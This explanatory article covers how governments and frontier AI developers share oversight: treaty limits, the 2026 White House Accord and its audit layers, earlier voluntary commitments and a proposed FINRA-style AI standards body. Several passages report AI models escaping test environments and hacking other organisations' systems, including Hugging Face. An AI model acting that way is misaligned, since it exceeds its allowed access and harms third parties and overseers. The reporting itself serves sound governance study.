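# Public-private agreements and oversight bodies for frontier AI developers

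## How a private company can be bound by an international arrangement

Public-private agreements and oversight bodies for frontier AI developers are arrangements in which governments and AI companies divide the work of making, checking and enforcing rules for the most capable AI systems. A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. Laws and proposals define these companies by computing power, revenue or test results. Some arrangements already exist, including a voluntary accord between a government and several developers, and a European code of practice that companies helped to draft. Others are still largely proposals, including an industry standards authority, an agreement between rivals to slow down, the certification of whole countries, a global agency that could inspect or pause a project, and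 joint development by states and firms.

A handful of private companies build frontier AI and people in nearly every country use it, but treaties, the main tool of international cooperation, create duties for states. Chesterman and Hall (2026) argue in *We can’t wait for an AI crisis before taking action* that AI governance is "primarily a public-private problem", not the contest between East and West it is commonly portrayed as, because every government, whatever its geopolitical alignment, is dealing with technology that private firms develop with very little public oversight.

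### Why treaties normally stop at the state

A treaty binds a state because the state consented to it, but a company gives no such consent. In 1928 the Permanent Court of International Justice held that an international agreement cannot, as such, create direct rights and obligations for private individuals. The court added that states may still agree on rules for individuals which national courts then enforce. Matos (2026), in *The Imposition of International Obligations on Domestic Non-State Actors*, calls the usual result an indirect obligation. The state owes other states a duty to regulate, and the company owes its duty only under domestic law. If the state never passes the required rule, the state is internationally liable and the company is not.

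International law imposes duties directly on companies in only a few areas. Carlos Manuel Vázquez, in *Direct vs. Indirect Obligations of Corporations Under International Law* (2005), counts mainly the norms on war crimes, crimes against humanity and forced labour. A set of propositions on the website Conflict of Laws adds the rules on deep-seabed activities, several treaties on civil liability, and resolutions of the UN Security Council. Courts have not settled how much further the list goes. Canada's Supreme Court found that customary international law can bind a mining company, while the US Supreme Court has considered corporate liability more than once without reaching a clear position. Matos argues that states can impose international duties directly on companies, even without a link of nationality or territory, so long as they respect the sovereignty of other states. On that view, nothing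 in legal theory prevents states from adopting a treaty that addresses AI developers by name, if they want one.

No international arrangement has yet bound private AI companies. The only binding AI treaty is the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, which the Council of Europe (2024), a human-rights organisation of 46 states, opened for signature in September 2024. Each party must apply it to public authorities and to private actors working on their behalf. For all other private actors, a party need only "address risks and impacts", by means it chooses and announces in a declaration. Norway declared that it would apply the convention's principles and obligations to companies, the European Union that it would do so through its own AI Act, and Ukraine that it would take "other appropriate measures". Hoxtell (2025), in *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation*, attributes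 the loose wording to the negotiations, in which American officials had no comprehensive domestic law to negotiate from and pressed for a treaty on public uses of AI alone. The Europeans accepted flexible terms to gain wider membership, knowing that the AI Act would apply in Europe regardless.

The convention also exempts research and development on systems not yet available for use, unless the testing itself could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law, so much of a frontier developer's work before release would seem to fall outside it. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) reports that the countries in its sample that negotiated or signed the convention did not thereby acquire any duty aimed at general-purpose AI. The convention is not in force because it needs five ratifications, including three from member states of the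 Council of Europe. The Dutch government's treaty database lists 21 signatories, including the United States and the United Kingdom, and one ratification, which the EU deposited on 15 May 2026. The EU is not a member state, so all three of the required member ratifications are still missing.

### Five routes to a company

A treaty usually binds a private company through the national law that implements it. For example, a company that wants to mine the deep seabed needs a sponsoring state, and that state must have laws requiring the company to comply with the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea.

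ITLOS's *Responsibilities and Obligations of States with Respect to Activities in the Area* (2011), an advisory opinion by the seabed chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea, explains how much a state must do to make its company comply. The state has a "responsibility to ensure" compliance, which the chamber read as a duty of due diligence, meaning that the state must do its utmost but does not guarantee the result. The standard is higher for riskier activities, and measures that were once sufficient may become insufficient as science advances. A state with reasonably appropriate laws and administrative measures is not liable for damage that its company still causes. The company is liable for its own breach and the state only for its own failure to supervise, and neither covers the other's share. The chamber recognized that damage could therefore go uncompensated when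 the company cannot pay and the state has met its duty, and it suggested a trust fund. If states copied this model for AI, a catastrophe could go uncompensated even if the developer's home government had done everything required of it.

A market-access condition allows a product into a country only if its maker, or its maker's home country, meets a standard. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of states that close their airspace to flights from jurisdictions without certification from the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO). Such a condition needs no cooperation from the developer's own government. However, its strength depends on the size of the market, and a ban on sales does not cover a model that a company trains and uses internally in its home country.

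A company can also be bound by joining a rule-making body and accepting its rules. The body can then fine, suspend or expel the company, as FINRA, the self-regulatory organisation for US securities brokers, does with its members. Expulsion is a serious penalty only if the firm cannot do business without membership, usually because a public law makes membership compulsory.

A party that controls a scarce input can use a contract to make a company's access conditional on following certain rules. According to the law firm WFW, a private company may explore or mine the international seabed only under a contract with the International Seabed Authority, on the Authority's rules. For AI, the inputs would be chips, cloud computing, public funds or access to another party's models. Ho and colleagues suggest making such access conditional on joining a governance regime, and note that the cloud and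 semiconductor industries are concentrated in a few countries. This leverage weakens as the company finds other suppliers.

Last, a company can sign an international operating agreement itself, as telecommunications operators did in Intelsat, the satellite organisation that governments set up by treaty. The company's duty then comes from its own consent. It is not unusual for a company to enter an agreement with an international body. For example, the Council of Europe (2026) has announced a framework cooperation agreement with Microsoft on AI and human rights. But agreeing to cooperate is much easier than agreeing to inspections or to be bound by other parties' votes.

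These routes can be combined, and the seabed regime uses two of them. The tribunal's chamber explained that a sponsoring state does not meet its treaty duty merely by signing an agreement with its company, because outsiders cannot invoke the agreement against the state and may never see its text. The regime is also weak where a company acts outside it. Nollkaemper (2026), in a legal opinion hosted by Greenpeace, considers whether the convention directly binds Dutch companies that work as subcontractors on seabed mining without the Authority's mandate, and what the Netherlands can do about them. The Authority is considering a request for a new advisory opinion, according to Antsygina (2026), in *The ISA’s Proposed Advisory Opinion and the Obligations of State Parties*. An AI agreement would face the same problem if a developer in a non-member country rented computing power from a firm in a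 member country.

### Three senses of "binding"

People call an arrangement binding when they mean quite different things, and the word causes trouble in this field.

A commitment binds a company morally when the company has made it publicly and would lose reputation by breaking it. The G7's October 2023 code of conduct for developers of advanced AI is an example. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) counts eleven commitments in the code and classes them as voluntary. Since February 2025, companies have published reports through the OECD, the organisation of mostly wealthy economies, on their conduct against the code. Matos cites the international lawyer Anne Peters for the view that a duty is a matter of goodwill if breaching it carries no legal responsibility. But *International Law in the Boardroom* (Parella, 2023) describes American corporations that complied with international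 law even where the "state pathway", the normal sequence from treaty to government to company, had broken down. Voluntary standards can also acquire legal consequences. Some investment treaties now protect an investor only if it meets standards of responsible business conduct that were originally voluntary.

A contract binds a company more strongly, because the other party can sue, withhold what it promised or end the contract. It protects only those who signed it. If a developer signs a contract promising a government that it will test its models, and the government chooses not to enforce the promise, another country or an injured person will normally have no claim.

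A law with sanctions binds a company whether or not the company agreed to it, and a public authority can fine the company, withdraw its permission to operate or take it to court. Legal obligations do not always carry sanctions, however, and Matos points out that an obligation can be fully legal even when no tribunal exists to apply it.

The Council of Europe's convention shows how easily different senses of "binding" can be confused. Once in force, it will legally bind states, but it will not bind companies until those states act. Portfolio's *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026), a Hungarian article, reports international lawyer Mujib Jimoh's view that the convention is "expressive hard law", meaning a treaty in form that for now works mainly as a signal. Governments gain reputation by signing and postpone the burdens of ratifying. Even so, signing has some legal effect, because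 a signatory must refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's purpose.

### Accountability and competition

Whichever sense applies, five questions decide who can hold whom to account.

- Who writes the rules? Governments, the companies, independent experts or some mixture of them may hold the pen, and whoever drafts also decides what the rules leave out.
- Who sees the evidence? Ho and colleagues describe a range that starts with self-reporting, as under the Paris climate agreement, passes through checks on whether a country enforces its own regulations, and ends with inspections of large data centres. States find it harder to agree the further along this range a proposal goes.
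- Who can impose a sanction, and is it large enough to matter to a company of this size?
- Who hears an appeal? In the seabed regime a specialised chamber does, and member states must enforce its decisions like judgments of their own highest courts.
- To whom does the body itself answer? A regulator may report to a parliament, a treaty body to its member states, an industry body to the firms that pay for it.

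The last of these questions matters because of regulatory capture, in which a regulator serves the firms it oversees more than the public. Capture can happen without bribery, because a regulator that depends on companies for technical knowledge, staff or money may come to see problems as they do. Companies also have far more at stake in each rule than any single member of the public. Frontier AI is vulnerable to capture because developers hold much of the expertise and nearly all of the evidence about the newest models. Capture is hard to prove, since a rule that suits the largest firms may also be the safest one.

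Excluding companies is not an easy remedy because, as *International Law in the Boardroom* points out, many international laws depend on corporate cooperation to succeed. Yet Parella observes in another article that corporations are often unwelcome in international lawmaking because of fears about their influence. Chesterman and Hall want companies to be "part of the conversation, but not owners of it", and argue that voluntary commitments cannot substitute for public authority. This principle is sound, but it doesn't settle how many seats companies get or whether they vote.

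Rules for a few very large companies also change the market they compete in. Audits, secure facilities and dangerous-capability tests cost a small developer about as much as a large one, so they burden the small developer more unless a threshold exempts it. The rules may shut out firms without a licence or whole countries outside the arrangement. Ho and colleagues expect that a small group of like-minded states would decide faster but find it harder to enlist other countries later. Developers that cooperate on safety need to share test results, incidents and perhaps release plans, and they could use the same information to limit competition among themselves.

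### An early map of the options

In July 2023, Ho and ten colleagues, a group that included staff of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, published an early typology of four international AI institutions. A Commission on Frontier AI would build scientific consensus on risks and opportunities, like the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, though they worry about thin research and political pressure. An Advanced AI Governance Organization would set safety standards, help countries apply them and perhaps monitor compliance, like ICAO or the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), but standard-setting is slow and states need a reason to join. A Frontier AI Collaborative, an international public-private partnership, would develop or buy advanced systems and widen access to them, which could also spread dangerous capabilities. An AI Safety Project would bring together researchers and computing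 power, like the physics laboratory CERN, but it would need companies to give it access to their models and could draw safety staff away from places that need them. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) keeps an international agency and a public-private partnership, now led by the United States and its allies, and adds national regulation and a treaty on the spread of advanced chips.

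## The White House Accord: voluntary commitments signed with a government

On 29 September 2026 President Donald Trump and the leaders of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on how the companies will control and audit their most capable models. It is much smaller than the institutions Ho and colleagues proposed in 2023, since it creates no new organisation and involves only one government. But the companies signed it themselves, so their commitments do not depend on a treaty or on a national law to implement one.

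*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes a two-page document, one page of which is signatures. Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for the chipmaker Nvidia. *Trump and six tech companies sign a voluntary artificial intelligence safety accord* (MercoPress, 2026) reports that on the same day Trump ordered federal agencies to use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence" and gave his science and technology adviser 60 days to propose a legal definition. The term in the accord's title therefore does not refer to a particular level of capability.

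Trump signed too, but only the companies made commitments. The government promised nothing in return, so by a strict definition the Accord is hardly a public-private compact. Trump presented it as an alternative to regulation. The Associated Press article *AI companies will ‘self-police,’ Trump says* (2026) quotes him as seeing "tremendous self-policing". A week earlier, at the UN General Assembly, the British prime minister had called for a single set of global principles and standards, and Trump had rejected pre-emptive regulation. MercoPress interprets the Accord as putting that American position into practice.

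### What the companies promised

Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* contains most of the accord's text. The accord begins with the principle that every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely, then sets out four "layers of controls and audits".

The accord's most basic commitment is to internal controls. Each company must monitor its models' capabilities and alignment (roughly, whether they behave as their developers intend) during training and deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. The controls must also ensure that models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". Covering training matters because the Council of Europe's convention exempts most research and development before release.

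The Accord's wording on hacking comes from the events of the summer. In July OpenAI revealed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform on which developers share AI models, during internal testing. Common Dreams' *'As Dangerous As It Is Absurd'* (2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta then disclosed further incidents. Anthropic alone reported four cases in which its Claude models got from a test environment onto the internet and entered other organisations' systems without permission. Mascellino connects the Accord's language to these disclosures, which explain why a short and general document is so specific about this one behaviour. The disclosures also suggest why the signatories did not limit the clause on unintended access to particular stages of a model's life, since the incidents happened in tests rather than in products in customer use.

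An internal team checks whether the controls work and whether the company has fixed any problems. The text does not specify which managers the team reports to or whether it can delay a release.

Next, the company must "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator". The auditor checks only whether the controls, monitoring and detection are "operating as intended", and the company decides what is intended. A developer with weak controls that work as designed could therefore pass the audit, and the auditor would not have to say whether the model was safe enough to release.

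Finally, an independent board committee receives reports from the internal teams and the outside auditors, and ensures that the company fixes the problems they find. Business Standard describes this as a way to stop safety from remaining a purely technical matter for engineers. It also makes it harder for the board to claim later that it did not know about the problems.

The companies also agree to meet regularly to set standards and best practices as models become more capable. They accept that "over time, it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", but they do not promise to support any such legislation. They promise to carry out the steps whether or not they become law.

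### The December deadlines

The Accord contained no dates. The administration set up an AI task force, which had formally adopted its charter by mid-October (Gold, 2026, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*). On 3 December its members met the companies and agreed a timetable, which CNA (2026) reported from a White House statement. CNA's report lists SpaceX in place of xAI.

| Part of the Accord | What the companies undertook | Date |
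|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Announce a process for implementing them | 31 December 2026 |
| Internal checking team | Form it | 31 December 2026 |
| External auditor | Hire one | 31 December 2026 |
| Internal controls | Have minimum internal standards in place | 31 January 2027 |
| Board committee | "Aim to" have it meet and review compliance | 31 January 2027 |

The timetable lets outsiders partly check whether companies keep their commitments. For example, they can check whether each company has an external auditor on 1 January 2027. The commitments vary in strength. The companies agreed to hire an auditor but will only "aim to" have the board committee meet. The minimum standards are internal, so each company may have its own. They are also due a month after the auditor, who will therefore start work before the company has settled the standards to audit against. The published dates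 do not include one for the first audit report, which customers and other governments would most want to see.

### Who checks, and who sees the results

The companies write the rules, individually through their internal controls and collectively through the regular meetings. Business Standard points out that the Accord names no common auditor and specifies no single testing method. The evidence goes to the auditor and the board committee, and the company has no duty to publish their findings or send them to the government. MercoPress notes that there are no consequences for a breach. The board answers to the shareholders, whose interests may differ from those of people outside the company, such as the patients and staff of a hospital hacked by an AI agent.

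Zuckerberg called the agreement "a start". Critics focused on the companies' freedom to set the terms. Kimberlee Weatherall, a law professor at the University of Sydney, told the BBC that the Accord lets companies "define what counts as safety", and Jeannie Paterson of the University of Melbourne warned of "only minimal safeguards".

Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, raises the more technical objection that the Accord does not define who is qualified to carry out an assessment, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore meet the same commitment with audits of very different quality. An auditor might accept a narrow scope and issue a favourable report that customers mistake for an endorsement of the whole system, or it might assess controls it helped design. Desai wants minimum qualifications, published methods, disclosure of commercial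 relationships and independent review of the auditors' work.

Desai is the chief executive of Schellman, a firm that sells accredited AI audits, and would probably gain business if the companies adopted her proposals. But her description of the gap is accurate, and anyone can confirm it from the text. It is less certain that accreditation would fill the gap, because Desai herself says that the people who understand how models behave are often not the people who understand auditing, and that neither background qualifies someone to assess everything. Even a well-qualified auditor would depend on the company that pays it, a problem that also arises in proposals for licensed private verifiers.

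### What could still enforce the promises

Trump called the Accord "morally binding", so any legal consequences would have to come from existing law, most plausibly the law on deceptive practices.

Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits unfair or deceptive practices in commerce. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US agency for consumer protection and competition, regards a claim as deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their decisions. An AI company that tells the public an independent auditor checks its models, when none does, may have deceived the customers who relied on the statement, even though the law did not require it to promise an audit. The Accord seems fairly vulnerable to this argument, because the signatories offer the four layers as a reason for customers and the public to trust the technology.

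The argument is stronger when the promise is exact. A promise to hire an external auditor by 31 December is either kept or broken. A promise of "robust" controls is much harder to prove broken, because a company can always say its controls were robust and the incident was unforeseeable. A promise to "aim to" hold a meeting is weaker still. The December timetable may therefore have given the Accord more legal weight than the original text did, although the White House did not describe the dates as legal duties.

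The FTC is already looking at some of these companies. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026), a law firm's summary from 30 October, reports that FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson has opened an investigation into several leading AI companies over potentially unfair or deceptive practices and risks to consumers. The firm expects the FTC to compel executives to testify and companies to hand over documents. That would give the government evidence that the Accord doesn't require anyone to provide. Because the investigation began before any of the Accord's deadlines, it can't yet show whether the FTC would treat a missed deadline as deception.

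This route has limits. The FTC chooses its cases, and private individuals cannot sue under section 5. For a first violation, the agency can usually obtain only an order to stop, with fines if the company disobeys it. Ferguson is also a vice chair of the task force overseeing the Accord, so he knows what the companies have promised, but he would have to accuse them of breaking an agreement that his own president has compared to a constitution. Foreign governments are not parties to the Accord and have no claim under it.

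Liability law and pressure from customers might also help. Baker Botts reports that the task force is studying whether existing liability laws can hold AI companies accountable for wrongdoing. A court deciding whether a developer took reasonable care might well consider the safeguards that the developer had publicly called critical. Business customers could refuse to buy from a developer that will not show them its audit.

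### How companies kept their earlier promises

Five of the six companies had signed similar promises before. In July 2023 the Biden White House secured eight voluntary commitments from seven AI developers. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. Among other things, the companies promised to red-team their models (have testers try to make them misbehave) and to share information about risks with each other and with governments. They also promised to protect their model weights, the trained parameters that a thief could copy to run the model, and to report publicly on capabilities and limitations.

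The White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments September 2023* (2023) limited its model-specific commitments to models more powerful than the signing company's current best. The companies intended to keep the commitments until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force. When the government later rescinded Biden's executive order on AI, the commitments stayed in place.

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang et al., 2025) grades all 16 signatories on 30 yes-or-no indicators, each based on a passage from the eight commitments, such as whether a company has external red-teaming or a programme for detecting insider threats. For each of the 480 combinations, the researchers searched the company's own publications up to the end of 2024 and awarded a point only if they found sufficient evidence. Two of them scored every combination independently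 and agreed in 75.6% of cases. The whole team settled the others.

The average company scored 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80% and Google with 77%, while Apple came last with 13%. The seven companies that signed first averaged 69%, compared with 45% for those that joined in September 2023. Performance also varied greatly between commitments. Every company reported on what its models can do, which also helps to market them. Only OpenAI and Anthropic shared non-public information with the government, through agreements that gave the US AI Safety Institute access to their models.

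Companies scored lowest on protecting model weights. The paper gives the average score as 17% in its abstract and 22.9% in its results. The difference matches an inconsistency in the score of one company, the software firm Palantir, which has 0% on this commitment in the paper's introduction and 100% in its table of scores. On either figure, at least ten of the 16 companies published nothing that earned a point.

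These scores measure what companies disclosed, which may differ from what they did. Apart from the commitment on public reporting, the companies had not promised to publish evidence, and it is reasonable to withhold some details about security. Wang and colleagues accept this, but note that each security indicator was met by at least one company, so the others could probably have disclosed more without harm. In other respects the grading was generous. Companies that make no audio or image models automatically passed most of the watermarking indicators, and a company kept its point for a helpful step even if it contradicted that step elsewhere. The study also cannot show whether the commitments changed what companies did. OpenAI, for example, may have promised to test its models because it was already testing them.

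The results are mildly encouraging about the companies that signed the Accord, but less so about its design. The five signatories in the study averaged 71%, well above the rest, and all five had published evidence of external red-teaming, compared with only half of the full group. They will therefore probably find outside auditors. How much those auditors will examine is more doubtful, since only OpenAI and Anthropic had shown that their red-teaming covered all the risks listed in the 2023 text.

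Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments be precise, fit each company's role in the industry and allow the public to verify them, for instance through a report after six months. The Accord is more precise than its predecessor, at least since December, but it gives Nvidia, mainly a chipmaker, the same duties as OpenAI. It is arguably weaker on public verification because it lacks its predecessor's commitment to publish safety evaluations.

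The other important precedent was an international agreement, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which 16 companies signed at the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024. The commitments covered risk management, accountability and transparency to outsiders. The signatories included Mistral AI of France, Zhipu.ai of China, G42 of the United Arab Emirates and Naver of South Korea, as well as Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and xAI. This membership is far wider than the Accord's, and it shows that American and Chinese developers can sign the same text when it is voluntary.

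The Seoul commitments centred on safety frameworks, in which each company describes how it will manage severe risks. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, an organisation that tests AI models, compared three such policies. All three set conditions for halting development or deployment if safeguards were insufficient, and all three stated an intention to explore oversight by boards or third parties. The Accord turns that intention into a promise. However, none of its four layers includes a condition for halting. If an auditor finds a serious problem, the company must fix it but may keep training or selling the model in the meantime.

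### The Dumfries House Principles

The day after the December meeting in Washington, King Charles III launched a set of AI principles at Buckingham Palace. The National reports that executives from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic, Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon attended and had helped produce the principles. The work began at a September meeting at Dumfries House, the king's Scottish property, which gave the principles their name. The National mentions company backing but no signatures.

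The principles aim to ensure that AI "best serves human dignity and benefits societies", and their backers did not design them to shape a future regulatory system. One principle goes somewhat further than the Accord, which has no provision on who pays when something goes wrong: "Developers and deployers should share a proportionate responsibility for foreseeable harms." But "proportionate" does not specify how the costs would be divided, and a company that has not signed has made no clear statement that a regulator could compare with its conduct. The principles also have a broader group of companies behind them, since Microsoft and Amazon took part, though a less demanding text attracts supporters more easily.

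The British government has more ambitious plans, and says it wants to use its G20 presidency to build a coalition of countries willing to regulate. The principles may be useful in that effort as a record of what the companies have said they can accept.

### Who did not sign, and what it does to competition

Far more companies attended the White House meeting on 29 September than signed the accord. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* lists Microsoft's chief executive Satya Nadella, Amazon's founder Jeff Bezos, and the heads of the chipmaker AMD and of Palantir among those who attended without signing. No foreign or small developer signed. Meta and Nvidia have released open-weight models, whose parameters anyone may download, but the companies whose main business is releasing such models, such as Mistral, did not sign.

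For now, the Accord probably has little effect on competition. Companies that have not signed can still train and sell models, and the cost of an auditor and a board committee is trivial for Google. If anything, the Accord puts signatories at a disadvantage, because they could lose time fixing a problem while a competitor releases its own model. The absence of Chinese developers adds to this concern. Trump describes AI as a race with China, and a signatory could use the same argument to justify interpreting its promises loosely.

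If Congress codified the Accord, as it has been invited to do, the six companies would in effect have drafted a law for competitors who had no part in writing it. An independent board committee suits a large corporation but is awkward for a start-up whose board consists of two founders and an investor. Desai warns that an audit process too expensive for smaller firms would leave gaps across the market. On competition policy, Ferguson has similarly cautioned against companies that use safety concerns to lobby for rules that serve as a "moat" around their business. Even without a law, customers could put similar but milder pressure on competitors if they began to treat participation in the Accord as a mark of quality.

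The Accord assumes that a company can monitor its model during deployment and fix what goes wrong. Open-weight developers cannot do this once they publish the weights, however much money they have, because other people run the model on their own machines, where the developer can neither monitor nor recall it. A legislature that copied the four layers into law unchanged might make open-weight frontier models very difficult to release. Some people would welcome that on safety grounds, but a decision this large should be deliberate, and companies that sell access to closed models would profit from it.

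Leaving out the smaller companies also weakens safety. In the study of the 2023 commitments, Stability AI and Inflection each scored 37% and Cohere 43%, so the lowest-scoring developers are largely ones the Accord does not cover. Their scores were low partly because some of the commitments never suited them. A graduated version, in which duties grow with the capability of a company's models, would address both problems, but someone would have to set the thresholds, and the Accord leaves standards to be written at meetings of the six companies.

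## An industry standards authority modelled on financial self-regulation

The Accord lets each company write its own controls and choose its own auditor. During 2026, developers and White House officials considered creating a body that could set one standard for the whole industry, modelled on FINRA, which regulates US securities brokers. Under early versions of the plan, the body would have worked under federal supervision and could eventually have kept a model that failed its tests off the American market. By late September, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were planning to set one up without the government.

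### How FINRA works

FINRA is a private organisation that writes rules for brokerage firms, inspects the firms and punishes violations. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency for the securities markets, supervises FINRA and, according to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026), "essentially farms out oversight" to it. FINRA oversees more than 3,000 firms, which help to fund it, according to Antena 3's *Mark Zuckerberg a avut o discuție secretă cu Donald Trump, sfârșită prost*, a Romanian summary of reporting by Politico. Federal law requires almost every firm that trades securities for the public to be a member, so a firm can avoid the fees and rules only by leaving the business.

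FINRA files proposed rules with the SEC, which normally has to approve them before they take effect. FINRA's examiners then check whether firms comply, and FINRA can fine, suspend or expel those that don't. A firm that loses its case can appeal to the SEC and then to a federal court.

FINRA's board includes governors from member firms, but governors from outside the industry must outnumber them. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy report a lingering worry about "composition drift", in which the public members acquire conflicts of interest and the board gradually loses its public focus (*The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, Council on Foreign Relations).

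FINRA mostly supervises how firms behave and plays little role in approving new investment products, whereas the proposed AI body would mainly test new products before release. FINRA is therefore a tested model for membership, funding and discipline, but not for the AI body's main job.

The SEC has also taken on much more of the work it shares with FINRA. Frazier (2026), in *Congress Cannot Copy and Paste FINRA into AI*, an article for the libertarian Cato Institute, traces this shift from the Securities Exchange Act of 1934, which left the stock exchanges largely to govern themselves. William O. Douglas, an early chairman of the SEC, said the government would keep "the shotgun, so to speak, behind the door". The Maloney Act extended this approach to trading outside the exchanges and led to FINRA's predecessor. Self-regulation then did not meet the markets' needs, and in 1975 Congress gave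 the SEC power to approve or review more of the private bodies' rules and penalties, to change their rules and to enforce federal law directly.

Frazier considers some of this shift justified, because self-regulatory bodies can investigate firms, judge them and bar them from a market. If AI followed the same path, a private authority could eventually become a public regulator. But in the securities industry, the 1975 reform came 41 years after the original law, and few people working on frontier AI expect to have that long to correct a weak design.

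### Limits on handing public power to a private body

The US Constitution restricts how much coercive power Congress can give to a private organisation. Courts have allowed private bodies to help regulate when they are subordinate to public officials who keep the final say. The more power a private body has over firms that object, the more government supervision and fair procedure it needs.

FINRA ran into this limit in *Alpine Securities Corp. v. FINRA*, in which Alpine, a brokerage firm, challenged FINRA's attempt to expel it through an expedited process. In 2024 the federal appeals court in Washington concluded that FINRA probably could not expel a member that way before the SEC had reviewed the merits. Frazier explains that expulsion from FINRA, unlike removal from a voluntary club, can put a firm out of the securities business. The court was ruling on a preliminary injunction, so it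 judged only which side was likely to win and did not settle whether the rest of FINRA's enforcement is constitutional. Frazier notes that the Horseracing Integrity and Safety Authority, a more recent private regulator created by Congress, has faced similar objections.

An AI standards body could avoid the constitutional problem by having no public power. It could publish tests, give advice and expel members who ignored it, and a developer that left would still be free to sell its models. The problem would arise if the law made the body's approval a condition of release. A private organisation could then block a product worth billions of dollars, and the reasoning in *Alpine* suggests that a federal agency would have to review the decision before it took effect.

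Someone must decide what happens to the model during that review. If the developer may release it while the agency deliberates, the test has not prevented anything, but if release must wait, the private body has in effect imposed the penalty before any public official has examined the case. A court might treat the refusal of a new product more leniently than the expulsion of an existing firm, but *Alpine* does not settle this. Frazier suggests that Congress set deadlines for the agency and specify in advance whether a developer may release a model with interim safeguards during an appeal. Interim release would suit a model that the company runs on its own servers and can withdraw, but not an open-weight model, which nobody can recall.

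Frazier argues that the supervision that makes a private regulator lawful also brings back the approvals, appeals and delays that self-regulation was meant to avoid. He would keep these slow procedures for decisions that compel disclosure, impose a penalty or block a release, and let private experts update technical standards continuously. This seems the most workable answer, although developers facing a costly new test will often argue that the standard is itself a way of blocking their releases.

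### Hassabis's proposal

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, published the best-known design for an AI version of FINRA on 14 July 2026. A writer in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, had already proposed a federally supervised self-regulatory organisation in April, and Google had proposed a similar structure called "FARO" in June.

Hassabis's *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* calls for a US Standards Body overseen by the federal government, with a board that includes independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers. Industry would likely provide most of the funding, because the body would need highly paid specialists and enough computing power to test large models. It would write the testing protocols and work with federal agencies and the US National Laboratories on national security tests.

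The proposal covers any model that reaches certain scores on a set of benchmarks, which the Standards Body would choose and regularly update. An organisation with such a model becomes a "Frontier Lab", wherever it is based and whether its models are open or closed. Start-ups and universities with less capable models are exempt. The body would encourage Frontier Labs to publish technical details, vet key staff, protect their systems against intrusion and spend enough on safety research.

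At the start, these labs would voluntarily share each new model for review up to 30 days before release. The reviewers would test what the model can do in cybersecurity, biology and other high-risk fields. They could also look for deception and attempts to get around safety guardrails, and check that people can read the model's reasoning. The body would update the tests, perhaps every quarter. It would at first develop them in consultation with the labs, but later build its own secret tests so that companies could not tune their models to the questions.

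Once the assessment protocol "is shown to be effective and robust", a frontier model would have to pass it before deployment in the United States. The essay doesn't specify who decides that the protocol is good enough, and that decision would turn a voluntary service into a regulator. Congress would presumably have to pass a law. According to a Hoover Institution paper on AI regulation, the administration's June 2026 order, which set up voluntary sharing of models with federal evaluators, expressly ruled out any reading that would authorise mandatory licensing or clearance before release. The order was also a weaker version of a draft that Trump had withdrawn.

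Hassabis says the framework could be "ratcheted up" if the danger became serious enough, even to coordinate a slowdown in development among the Frontier Labs. This is the most ambitious power in the essay, but he describes it in half a sentence and doesn't specify a trigger, voting rule or method of enforcement. FINRA has no similar power to slow down its whole industry. Whether competing companies may lawfully agree to a slowdown depends on competition law.

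A review tied to release also misses risks that arise earlier in development. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during internal testing, and a review in the last month before release would have come too late to stop them. The tests for deception might reveal a tendency towards such behaviour in a finished model, but they wouldn't control how a company uses an unfinished one. The Accord covers more of the development process, since its internal controls apply during training.

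Hassabis presents his proposed American body as "a strong starting point" for shared international standards. He hopes it would encourage governments to agree on how to manage the worst risks and share the benefits. He does not describe a treaty, a procedure for recognising foreign tests or a role for foreign governments in the body.

### From the White House to a private plan

The proposal quickly found support. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, called it "excellent", according to Axios's *AI godfathers converge on regulations* (2026). Hassabis told Axios that he wanted the body to be operating before the end of the year. Three days after his essay appeared, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a FINRA-style plan that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped to develop. According to PYMNTS's *White House Weighs Regulator to Police AI Models*, the plan was with the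 White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, and the new regulator would report to the SEC. How the regulator would be funded and what assessments it would carry out remained unclear. The SEC would have been an odd supervisor because it has a great deal of expertise in self-regulatory organisations but very little in biological weapons or computer intrusion.

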